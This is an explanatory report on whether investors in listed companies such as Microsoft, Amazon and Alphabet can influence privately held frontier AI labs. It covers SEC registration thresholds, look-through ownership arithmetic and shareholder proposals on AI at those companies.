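# Can stock-market investors influence privately held frontier AI labs?

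## Which AI labs are private, and what investors can normally do

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some are divisions of listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Meta trains its own models. Others began as private companies, which sell shares only to investors they choose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was private until November 2026. A pension fund or a saver with a brokerage account cannot buy shares in a private lab on an exchange. But many of them indirectly own part of one, because listed companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia hold stakes in the labs, and most broad stock funds hold shares in those companies.

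Whether such a stake gives investors any say over what a lab does depends first on which labs are private, which changed twice in 2026, and then on the rights that shareholders have.

### The labs in December 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came to the stock market inside another business. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired it in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public.) Trading began on 12 June on Nasdaq and Nasdaq Texas, as Gioino (2026) reported. Nobody can buy xAI on its own any more: whoever wants the lab has to take the rockets too. Anthropic listed as itself, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day.

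In June, OpenAI announced that it had sent a draft S-1, the document a company files before a public sale of shares, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The draft was confidential, so investors could not see its contents. OpenAI had not decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026, partly on grounds of AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, the expected date was the first half of 2027, and OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First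 Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*.

| Lab | Status | Main listed backers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft S-1 in June 2026, no listing in 2026 | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Amazon and Alphabet; smaller holders include Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since 12 June 2026 | Alphabet, Nvidia, AMD (as holders of SpaceX) |
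| Safe Superintelligence (US) | Private as of 2025 | Alphabet, Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Private as of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow |
| Mistral (France) | Private as of 2025 | ASML, Nvidia |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private as of 2025 | None known; it grew out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund |
| Moonshot (China) | Private as of 2025 | Alibaba, Tencent |

The last five rows are less certain than the first three because they are based on funding rounds reported up to 2025, and some of these labs may have taken on other backers or changed status since then. Such gaps are normal because private companies have no general duty to tell the public who owns them.

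The figures are much better for the two labs that have gone public. According to Anthropic's final prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% on the day of listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). SpaceX's largest institutional holder is Alphabet, whose stake was worth about $94 billion at the end of June, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026). Alphabet invested $900 million in SpaceX as a rocket company in 2015, and eleven years later that investment also gave it a stake in an AI lab. Nvidia got its stake through a 2025 investment in xAI. It held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares at the end of June and, according to Fortune (2026), first gave the position a value in its August filing. Fierce Network's *Nvidia and Alphabet hold $115B worth of SpaceX stock* puts the combined holdings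 of Alphabet, Nvidia and AMD at $115.5 billion, so AMD's part must be about half a billion.

### What makes a company public

In everyday speech, a public company is one whose shares trade on an exchange. Under US law, it is one that must file regular reports with the SEC. *Preserving and Promoting the Private Company Ecosystem*, a paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, explains that a company typically takes on this duty when it sells securities to the public, lists them on a national exchange, or passes a certain size and number of investors.

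To sell shares to the public, a company must register the offering by filing a registration statement (the S-1), which contains the prospectus for buyers. It cannot complete any sale until the SEC declares the statement effective. A company can also sell shares without registering them if the sale qualifies for an exemption, usually by selling to institutions and wealthy individuals. Anthropic did both at once in November. It and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in a registered offering at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold 313 million nonvoting shares at the same price in an unregistered sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm, for about $26.0 billion.

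A lab's need for money does not by itself force it to go public, at least while private investors can supply enough. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, half a year before it listed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's private round in March raised $122 billion, more than either Anthropic or SpaceX raised from public investors.

The last of the three triggers, the number of holders, is the only one that can apply against a company's will. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to register a class of shares once it has too many holders. According to the SEC, the threshold is more than $10 million in total assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders who are not accredited investors (people and institutions that meet the SEC's tests of wealth, income or expertise). The law firm Cooley explains on Cooley GO that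 a company checks at the end of each fiscal year and, if it is over the threshold, must report like a public company even if it has never held an IPO. Any frontier lab has far more than $10 million in assets, so whether it must register depends on how its holders are counted.

The limit was 500 holders of any kind until the JOBS Act raised it in 2012, according to *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, by the law firm Ward and Smith. A company may leave people out of the count if they received their shares under an employee compensation plan in an exempt offering, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*. A lab can therefore pay thousands of staff in stock this way without getting closer to the limit.

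Pooled money makes a larger difference, because an organization counts as one holder of record however many people have money in it. Under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, a holder of record is a person whom the company's own list of security holders identifies as the owner, and a corporation, partnership or other organization on that list counts as one person. This includes venture funds and special purpose vehicles, which are companies formed to hold a single investment. If fifty such vehicles, each with 300 investors, bought into a lab, 15,000 people would have money in it, but the lab would add only fifty holders of record.

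Shares in brokerage accounts are counted in a similar way. PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* explains that a company can't count a central depository such as Cede & Co., which holds stock on behalf of brokers and banks, as a single holder, and must count the accounts behind it instead. But the company can usually count a broker as one holder, however many clients' shares the broker holds in its own name, as Ward and Smith point out.

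An anti-abuse provision requires a company to count the individual investors behind a fund or other holding arrangement if it knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement exists primarily to get around the registration rules. The word "primarily" narrows the provision considerably, since a fund nearly always has some other reason to exist. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, expressed concern about the "explosive growth of private markets" and suggested changing the definition of "held of record", but the SEC had not acted on this by January 2023, according to *How Would the SEC Revisit the Definition of Securities Held of Record?* (2023). In practice, a lab that watches its shareholder list can stay private at almost any size. These rules are American, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are subject mainly to the company law of their own countries.

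### What a listing gives shareholders

LexisNexis' *Registration Requirements under Section 12 of the Exchange Act* (2025) lists the duties that come with registration: periodic and current reports, disclosure of large owners, and the proxy rules, which govern how a company asks its shareholders for their votes. A public company files annual and quarterly accounts, as Perkins Coie's *You're a Public Company?* describes, and shorter notices when something important happens in between. Anyone can read these filings, including people who own no shares.

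Shareholders also vote on directors, usually every year, and on large matters such as mergers. For decades the SEC's proxy rules have let shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough put proposals on the ballot at the annual meeting. These shareholder proposals are usually requests, which the board can decline even if they pass. Between meetings, large investors write to directors and meet with them, a practice called engagement. No law entitles them to a meeting, but boards that will want their votes tend to grant one. Investors who buy stock in a registered offering can sue for damages over false statements in the registration statement, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Shareholders can also sue to hold directors to their duties.

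An outside investor in a private company has fewer of these tools. The company doesn't have to file public reports, so the investor sees only the accounts that a contract or state law entitles it to see, and everyone else sees what the company chooses to publish. When Stokel-Walker (2026) asked about OpenAI's oversight for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it need not make much public. The investor also lacks the federal right to put a proposal on the ballot, because that right comes with registration. Engagement depends on whether the company wants something from the investor, such as more money.

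Rights to vote and sue apply only partly to investors in private companies. State corporate law lets holders of voting shares vote in private companies too, but a private company can choose to sell outsiders non-voting shares. Federal law against fraud covers private sales, but a buyer in a private round can't sue over a misleading registration statement because there isn't one. Shareholders can still sue the directors under state law. All of this assumes that the investor owns shares in the lab. Someone who invests through a special purpose vehicle owns part of the vehicle, and its manager deals with the lab.

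A stock-market listing does not guarantee investors power either. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows on its cover that Musk controls the company through shares with ten votes each. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on general matters. Shareholders in both companies have gained access to company reports and the right to sell at a market price, but they cannot expect to win a vote against Musk or the founders.

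### Stewardship, voice and exit

Stewardship is investors' term for using votes, dialogue and their other rights as owners to influence a company. Asset managers and pension funds, which hold shares on behalf of other people, do much of it. One fund may want higher returns from a single company, while another that owns shares across the market may worry that one company's conduct could damage the rest of its portfolio.

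Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people respond to an organization that disappoints them. They can complain and try to change it (voice), or they can leave (exit). For an investor, voice means speaking and voting as an owner, and exit means selling the shares or refusing to put in money when the company next asks for it. A complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave. Both are easy in a listed company, where even a small shareholder can vote online and sell shares the same day. In a private company, selling often requires the company's consent as well as a buyer, so an investor's best chance to make demands is before investing.

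### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director.

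Directors may turn down profit for the sake of the mission, so a shareholder who wants only returns has a weaker case against them than at an ordinary company. Shareholders who want more caution can appeal to the mission, but will find it hard to enforce. The Delaware statute that governs both companies protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. To sue over how directors balance profit and mission in a private company, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares. At the $852 billion valuation that CBS News gave for OpenAI in June, that would be a stake of roughly $17 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price.

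## What it means for an investor to reach a private lab

An investor reaches a lab when something the investor does leads the lab to act differently than it otherwise would have. For example, the lab might release a model in June instead of March, or publish a report it would have kept to itself. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, uses much the same test: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Owning even a large part of a lab's value doesn't meet this test.

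Exposure, information, influence and control can all look like reach, but they are different from it. An investor has exposure when their wealth rises and falls with the lab's. Every Microsoft shareholder has exposure to OpenAI, and most have never tried to change anything there. Information is knowledge of what the lab is doing, and a fund can read everything a lab publishes without changing what the lab does. Influence is a standing ability to have one's wishes count when the lab decides. An investor with a board seat usually has influence, though the lab may listen and then go ahead anyway. Control is the power to make the decision over the managers' objections, which the OpenAI Foundation has at OpenAI.

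Control and influence make it easier for an investor to reach a lab, but neither is necessary. If so many people sell AI stocks that a lab can no longer raise money, the lab may cancel a project even though no seller spoke to it. The definition covers that case because it doesn't depend on what the sellers intended. It also covers investors who push a lab to go faster.

### How much of OpenAI a Microsoft shareholder owns

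Exposure is the easiest of these to put a number on. An investor's look-through interest is the share of a lab's economic value that the investor holds through a listed partner. To find it, multiply the investor's share of the partner by the partner's share of the lab. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 25% in its annual report for the year to June 2026, so for a fund with 5% of Microsoft the sum is:

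5% × 25% = 1.25%

That is about $10.7 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Microsoft has roughly 7.4 billion shares, so its whole stake in OpenAI is worth about $29 per share, and someone with 100 shares indirectly holds about $2,900 of OpenAI.

Interests held through different partners add up. On the day Anthropic listed, a fund with 5% of Amazon and 5% of Alphabet indirectly held 0.73% of Anthropic through Amazon and 0.67% through Alphabet, a total of 1.4% before buying any Anthropic shares itself.

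The percentage can shrink even if the fund does nothing, because a lab that raises money issues new shares to other investors. Deep Quarry noted that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27% in October 2025 and would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's latest funding rounds. The stake was still about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), and three months later it was 25%. Our fund's interest would have fallen from 1.63% to 1.35% and then to 1.25%. A smaller percentage can still be worth more if the new investors pay a high enough price.

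These figures are approximate. The 25% is an "as-converted" number, which treats every security that could become an ordinary share as if it already were one. Microsoft also notes that its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share, so it would not automatically receive a quarter of what was left. The calculation leaves out trade between the two companies. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in that fiscal year, so its shareholders also depend on OpenAI as a customer.

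### Why votes do not pass through

Votes don't multiply down the chain as economic interests do. The fund with 5% of Microsoft has 5% of the votes at Microsoft's annual meeting and none at OpenAI. The law treats a corporation as a person separate from its shareholders, so the stake in OpenAI belongs to Microsoft itself, and Microsoft's directors and managers decide how to use any rights that come with it.

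The US Supreme Court applied this principle to a much closer relationship in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003; text on FindLaw). Farm workers had sued Dole over exposure to a pesticide, and Dole brought two Israeli chemical companies into the case. The two companies claimed procedural rights that US law gives to companies in which a foreign state owns most of the shares. Israel had at one time owned all of the first company in a chain of four, each of which owned most of the next, and the two chemical companies were the last two. The Court held that Israel did not own a majority of the shares in either, since other corporations held those shares. Israel's considerable control over the two companies did not change the result, because control and ownership are distinct concepts. Owning a subsidiary's shares does not in itself make a parent the owner of the subsidiary's assets, according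 to vLex's summary of the ruling.

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI as a company incorporated there, is similar. A shareholder has an interest in the company's profits and in what remains at liquidation, according to a later case quoted in Go Syfert's *Buechner v. Farbenfabriken Bayer Aktiengesell* (1959). This affects lawsuits as well as votes. Someone who owns 10% of Microsoft has a look-through interest of 2.5% in OpenAI, which is above the 2% needed to sue over OpenAI's balance of profit and mission. But the statute counts only shares in OpenAI itself, so Microsoft would qualify and its shareholder would not.

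A legislature could change these rules and give a partner's shareholders some rights at a lab. The majority in *Dole* pointed to statutes in which Congress had written "direct and indirect" ownership when it wanted to include ownership through intermediate companies. Justice Breyer, dissenting on the ownership point, argued that "own" has no fixed technical meaning and that courts should read it in light of a statute's purpose. Pargendler (2024) criticizes lawyers for inferring from a corporation's status as a separate legal person that the law must insulate it from its shareholders in every context. But a court is unlikely to give shareholders these rights without legislation, because judges "pierce the corporate veil" only rarely, mostly in cases of fraud.

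A chain of companies can give an investor more power than the size of their investment would suggest. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis, 2000) describes owners who control a company through a majority stake in another company above it. Someone with 51% of a company that holds 51% of a second company can control both, with only 26% of the second one's value. Microsoft's shareholders don't have this kind of control over OpenAI, because no holder has a majority of Microsoft and Microsoft has no majority of OpenAI.

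### The argument for indirect reach

A shareholder with no vote at the lab has to get the listed partner to act. The argument that this can work has four premises:

1. Holders can move the listed partner.
2. The partner can move the lab.
3. The partner will use that power for the holders' purpose.
4. The lab's conduct then changes as the holders asked.

The conclusion can be implausible even if each of the four premises is plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%.

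Shareholders have limited power to influence the partner because their proposals are usually only requests. At Alphabet, the two founders hold about half of the votes, so outside shareholders can rarely pass even a request that the founders oppose. But directors who ignore a large bloc of shareholders may face those same shareholders at the next board election.

A partner with a minority stake will find it hard to change what a lab does. At OpenAI, even a majority of the equity would not be enough to choose the board, because the foundation does that. Under the accounting rules Microsoft describes, an owner must include certain companies in its own accounts if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to their performance and a significant share in their gains or losses. Microsoft concluded that none of its investments in such companies meets this test, and it uses the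 equity method for OpenAI, which is meant for owners with significant influence but no control. Elizabeth Pollman's *Startup Governance* (2019) points out that investors in venture-backed companies often want different things because they bought at different times and on different terms, so a partner that wants caution may be opposed by another investor that wants speed. But a partner may also have contracts with the lab, and a partner that supplies the lab's computing power could have more influence than its shares alone would give it.

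Even a powerful partner might not want what its shareholders want. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft described its relationship with OpenAI in terms of a roughly tenfold return on its investment, an extra $250 billion of contracted cloud services, a share of revenue and rights to intellectual property. A year later, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in a single quarter, about 11% of its total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Shareholders who want OpenAI to train fewer large models are asking Microsoft to sell less computing power. They have a better chance of success when they ask for something that also protects Microsoft's revenue, such as fewer security failures.

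Liability gives a partner another reason to keep its distance. In an Illinois case that followed a fatal refinery fire, reproduced in Cetient's *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc*, the plaintiffs said the refinery's parent company had imposed a cost-cutting strategy that led to untrained operators doing dangerous maintenance work. The state's highest court accepted that a parent can be directly liable when it dictates how a subsidiary operates, while a parent that acts as an ordinary investor is not. A partner with a quarter of a lab is further from the lab's operations than a parent is, but its lawyers might still prefer that it give no orders. (Orders to be more careful would presumably be less risky than orders to cut costs.)

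That leaves the lab's conduct. A lab can answer a request for a safety report with one that discloses little, or promise a review that changes nothing. Outsiders would struggle to detect either at a private lab. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) argues that even the federal rule against securities fraud is enforced relatively lightly at private companies. And when a lab does change course around the time investors write to it, the cause may be a regulator or a competitor.

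### Leaving instead of asking

The four premises describe voice, in Hirschman's sense, passed from one company to the next. A Microsoft shareholder who dislikes what OpenAI is doing can also exit by selling, but somebody else buys the shares, and OpenAI has as much money as before. Selling affects the lab only if enough shareholders do it to make money scarcer or more expensive for the partner or the lab.

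Research on large private companies gives some reason to doubt that stock-market investors can easily reach a private lab. Elisabeth de Fontenay's *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017) argues that looser rules on private fundraising have let companies raise large sums without going public. These companies also benefit from listed companies' prices and disclosures, which private investors use to value them. George Georgiev's *The Breakdown of the Public–Private Divide in Securities Law* (2021) makes the related argument that the legal line between public and private companies no longer works as it once did. OpenAI's $122 billion private round fits both accounts. Still, some private funding comes from listed companies, whose shareholders can object to how those companies spend their money.

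Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If the funds most worried about AI safety sell their Microsoft shares, the remaining holders will on average be less worried. Index funds have to hold whatever is in the index, so they rely almost entirely on voice.

### Investors who own the whole market

A fund that owns a piece of almost every listed company, which scholars call a universal owner, has reason to care about the harm a lab does to other companies because it owns those too. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company on the market, and a lab releases a model in a hurry. Microsoft gains $10 billion from the release, while cyberattacks that the model makes easier cost other listed companies $30 billion. An investor who owns only Microsoft gains from the release. The fund gains $0.5 billion on Microsoft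 but loses $1.5 billion on the other companies, so it should have wanted the lab to wait.

*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) develops this argument for climate change, where diversified investors have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions. These investors can rationally accept a loss at one company if it prevents larger losses across their portfolios, according to a Jotwell review of the article. For AI, this would give investors a financial goal that the listed partner doesn't share, which makes the argument's third premise harder to satisfy.

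Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, sets two tests for the theory: whether the goal is best for the portfolio, and whether investors can do much to bring it about. The theory ran into problems on both when Gosling applied them to the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The first test looks at least as hard to meet for AI. If AI makes most companies more productive, a universal owner also gains across its whole portfolio from faster progress, and nobody knows how to weigh that gain against the risk of a disaster. Harm to people who own no shares counts only where it also hurts companies.

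Company law is another obstacle. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its business did to the rest of its diversified shareholders' portfolios. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Directors of a Delaware company can press a lab to be careful for their company's sake, but they have no duty to do so to protect their shareholders' other holdings.

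The most common reply to the universal-owner argument is that fund managers gain little from influencing companies. In the example above, a more careful release would have saved the fund's clients $1 billion. A manager that charges 0.05% of assets a year would earn an extra $500,000 a year in fees, and would have to pay staff who understand AI labs out of that. A rival with the same portfolio would get the same benefit without paying for the staff. Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), argue that index fund managers therefore spend too little on stewardship and defer too much to company managers.

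This reply is strong against BlackRock and Vanguard, which manage other people's money for low fees, but weaker against a public pension fund such as CalPERS, which invests for its own members and doesn't depend on fees. But the managers with the weakest incentives have the largest stakes, while a pension fund typically owns a much smaller share of each company and needs allies to influence it.

### Three cases

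Suppose every Microsoft shareholder wants OpenAI to publish a safety report it would otherwise keep private. Through Microsoft, they together own about a quarter of OpenAI's value. So far they have only a financial stake in OpenAI and a shared wish. If they vote for the report and Microsoft's board takes up the request, they have influenced Microsoft. They reach OpenAI only if it publishes the report and would not have done so without them. That reach would be collective, since the outcome would probably have been the same without any one small shareholder's vote.

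In another case, a single shareholder persuades Amazon to disclose more about its stake in Anthropic. The shareholder succeeds in changing what a listed partner does, but gains only information about the lab. The shareholder would reach Anthropic if the disclosure led the lab to behave differently, for example because it expected investors to ask about a practice that Amazon now had to describe. This example matters less now that Anthropic is itself listed and has to file its own reports.

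Suppose that investors sell AI stocks heavily, borrowing becomes more expensive, and a lab delays a data center as a result. This counts as reach, even though nobody asked for the delay and the sellers may only have wanted to protect their savings. Most of the four-premise argument isn't needed here, because no partner has to agree to pass on a message. But it is hard to show that a sell-off caused a delay, because the lab may be waiting for chips or a power connection instead. Microsoft's shares fell almost 4% in late trading in October 2025 after it revealed the scale of its OpenAI investment and plans for higher spending, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock falls on AI spending concerns and lack of clarity* (2025). The fall shows that investors were unhappy, but to count it as reach, we would also need evidence that OpenAI changed its plans because of it.

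## What shareholders have asked listed partners to do

The argument that stock-market investors can influence private labs indirectly depends on shareholders being able to influence a lab's listed partner. Shareholder proposals are the best public record of their attempts, because companies publish the request, the board's response and the vote results.

Most AI proposals at these companies concern the partner's own products, and many others concern how customers use them. Hardly any address the partner's stake in a lab or dependence on one. The clearest exceptions are a proposal at Amazon in November 2026 and a 2025 vote on whether Tesla should buy into xAI.

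Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025 is a good sample. The company owned about 27% of OpenAI at the time, and six proposals from shareholders were on the ballot. Microsoft (2025) published the results, which leave abstentions out of the percentages:

| Request | What it concerned | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of censorship risks in the European Security Program | A Microsoft program | 0.79% |
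| Report on censorship in generative AI | Microsoft's AI products | 0.69% |
| Report on AI data usage | Microsoft's AI products | 13.36% |
| Report on data operations in "human rights hotspots" | Where Microsoft runs data centers | 27.48% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | Customers' use of AI and cloud services | 26.34% |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas | Customers' use of AI | 8.75% |

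Nobody had asked the board what it was doing with its share of OpenAI.

### The partner's own AI products

In 2023, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft's board for a yearly report on the risks to the company's business and to public welfare from its role in generating or spreading misinformation through AI. The report would also cover what Microsoft planned to do about those risks and how well its efforts worked. According to the full text on GeekWire, the filers supported their case against Microsoft by citing its reported investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI, Sam Altman's worry about large-scale disinformation, and cases in which "Microsoft's ChatGPT", as they called it, had made things up. They didn't ask what Microsoft could get OpenAI to change.

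The board recommended voting against the proposal. It argued that Microsoft already reported on disinformation under European and Australian codes of practice and had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. It added that Microsoft had promised the US government in July 2023 to publish a yearly transparency report on AI, with the first due by June 2024. Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and co-founder of the band Nirvana, presented the filers' case at the December meeting and accused the company of rushing its AI to market. The proposal won over 21% of the votes, according to Open MIC, a nonprofit that worked with Arjuna on the campaign.

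Microsoft published its first transparency report in May 2024. Open MIC noted that the report covered some of the issues in the proposal, but acknowledged that Microsoft did not present it as a response. The vote can't have prompted the report, because the board had already announced it when arguing against the proposal, but the filers may have influenced its contents.

The report includes a test of Microsoft Designer, an image generator, by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Open MIC says the app produced harmful content in 12% of the test scenarios, and in 3.6% after Microsoft adjusted the safety settings. A company can adjust such settings in its own app whichever lab built the underlying model. So even when shareholders get a partner to make its products safer, the lab may not have to do anything.

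Open MIC, Arjuna and the campaign group Ekō filed the proposal again in July 2024 because Microsoft's report had few figures that would let outsiders track harm from year to year. It failed again that December. An earlier proposal of Arjuna's own, however, had led Microsoft to commission and publish a report on its sexual harassment and gender discrimination policies. When enough shareholders agree, they can evidently get Microsoft to at least publish a report.

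The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that files proposals at many large companies, asked Microsoft in 2024 and again in 2025 for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop and train its AI. The report would also cover the steps Microsoft takes to reduce those risks and how it measures their success. The 2024 proposal, which the NLPC supported with a memo to shareholders titled *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024), won 36% of the votes.

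NLPC asked only for a report on Microsoft's own AI offerings, but four of its five complaints about Microsoft's record on data involved OpenAI. The text of its request is in *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in a database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. NLPC repeated an allegation that OpenAI had scraped private conversations and medical data from the web, and noted that a former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. It warned that Microsoft or OpenAI might use confidential information that customers type in, and mentioned the New York Times' copyright suit against both companies.

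Microsoft's board opposed the proposal, and support fell from 36% to 13.36%. The National Legal and Policy Center's *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025) describes the proposal as the same as the earlier one, so some large holders presumably changed their minds, though it isn't clear why. NLPC also told the meeting that Microsoft had made only minimal changes to its AI reporting since the 36% vote.

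Under SEC rules, a company can leave out a proposal on much the same subject as a recent one that won too few votes. The minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if twice and 25% if three times or more. Support for NLPC's proposal fell to 13.36% on the second vote, below the 15% it needed, so Microsoft could keep a new version off the ballot for about three years.

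Alphabet has received similar requests about its own AI. One, in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, has nearly the same wording as NLPC's. In another, Vancity Investment Management, a Vancouver firm, asked for a third-party assessment of misinformation risks. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* recounts one of Vancity's examples, in which Google removed its Gemma model from one of its services in October 2025 after a US senator said the model had invented criminal allegations about her. Alphabet could act on the complaint alone because Google built Gemma, whereas Microsoft would need OpenAI's cooperation to change how OpenAI trains a model.

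Other shareholders filed proposals in 2026 asking Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how their data centers' growing electricity demand fits with their climate commitments, according to As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech’s AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026).

### What customers do with the technology

More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, supported a proposal at Alphabet's 2026 meeting about governments' use of its cloud and AI services. They wanted a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could help governments with surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Their main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its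 tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

Alphabet's management opposed the proposal, and the investors wrote to request a meeting. Together they manage $1.15 trillion, but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. They gained a much larger ally in Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. They still didn't expect to win the vote on 5 June, but they hoped the pressure would get Alphabet to review its practices.

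In July 2025, 59 Microsoft shareholders with more than $80 million of stock filed a human rights proposal. It asked the board to assess how well the company checks whether customers, including armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. The board recommended voting against the proposal, which received 26.34% of the votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and a major proxy adviser (a firm that advises funds on how to vote) supported it, according to the Anti-Defamation League, which opposed it as politically motivated.

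A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, and 55 other shareholders have put the request on the ballot again for 8 December 2026. They hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, almost four times as much as the previous year's filers held, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

Microsoft acted on this subject between the first filing and the first vote. The filers' brief, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, cites a Guardian report of 25 September 2025 that the company had restricted the Israeli military's use of certain technologies. Journalists had revealed that the military was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's own first review had missed. The proposal had been filed twelve weeks earlier, but the press investigations are a more likely cause of the restrictions. Employees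 had also been raising the same concerns since 2024. In June 2026, Microsoft published a summary of its second review. Investor Advocates for Social Justice considers it inadequate, partly because Microsoft did not explain its methods or say whether the surveillance data had helped the military choose targets in Gaza.

The restriction shows that a cloud company can limit what a powerful customer does with its services. OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest cloud customers, but the filers have not asked Microsoft to check on OpenAI in the same way.

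Amazon moved to keep a proposal about its AI services for Israel and the US Department of Homeland Security off its 2026 ballot. A lawyer for the company argued that the proposal resembled earlier ones from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, and that the 2024 version had received too few votes to qualify for another vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*. In April, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups called on shareholders to vote out four Amazon directors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The groups accused the directors of improperly excluding shareholder proposals and failing to engage with the people who filed them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

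### The proposal about Amazon's return on AI

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, has come closest to asking a partner about its stakes in labs. On 30 November 2026 it published a proposal for Amazon's 2027 annual meeting. SOC wants the board to report Amazon's returns on data centers, its own AI models and its investments in AI labs. The report would also have to estimate the future revenue Amazon needs for these investments to match the company's performance over the past ten years.

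Such an estimate is simple in principle. Suppose that Amazon has invested $220 billion and that shareholders are used to a return of 15% a year. The investment then has to bring in $33 billion of profit a year. If Amazon keeps 30 cents of every dollar of AI revenue after all costs, it needs $110 billion in revenue. (The 15% and the 30 cents are made up for this example. Amazon's own figures are what SOC wants to know.)

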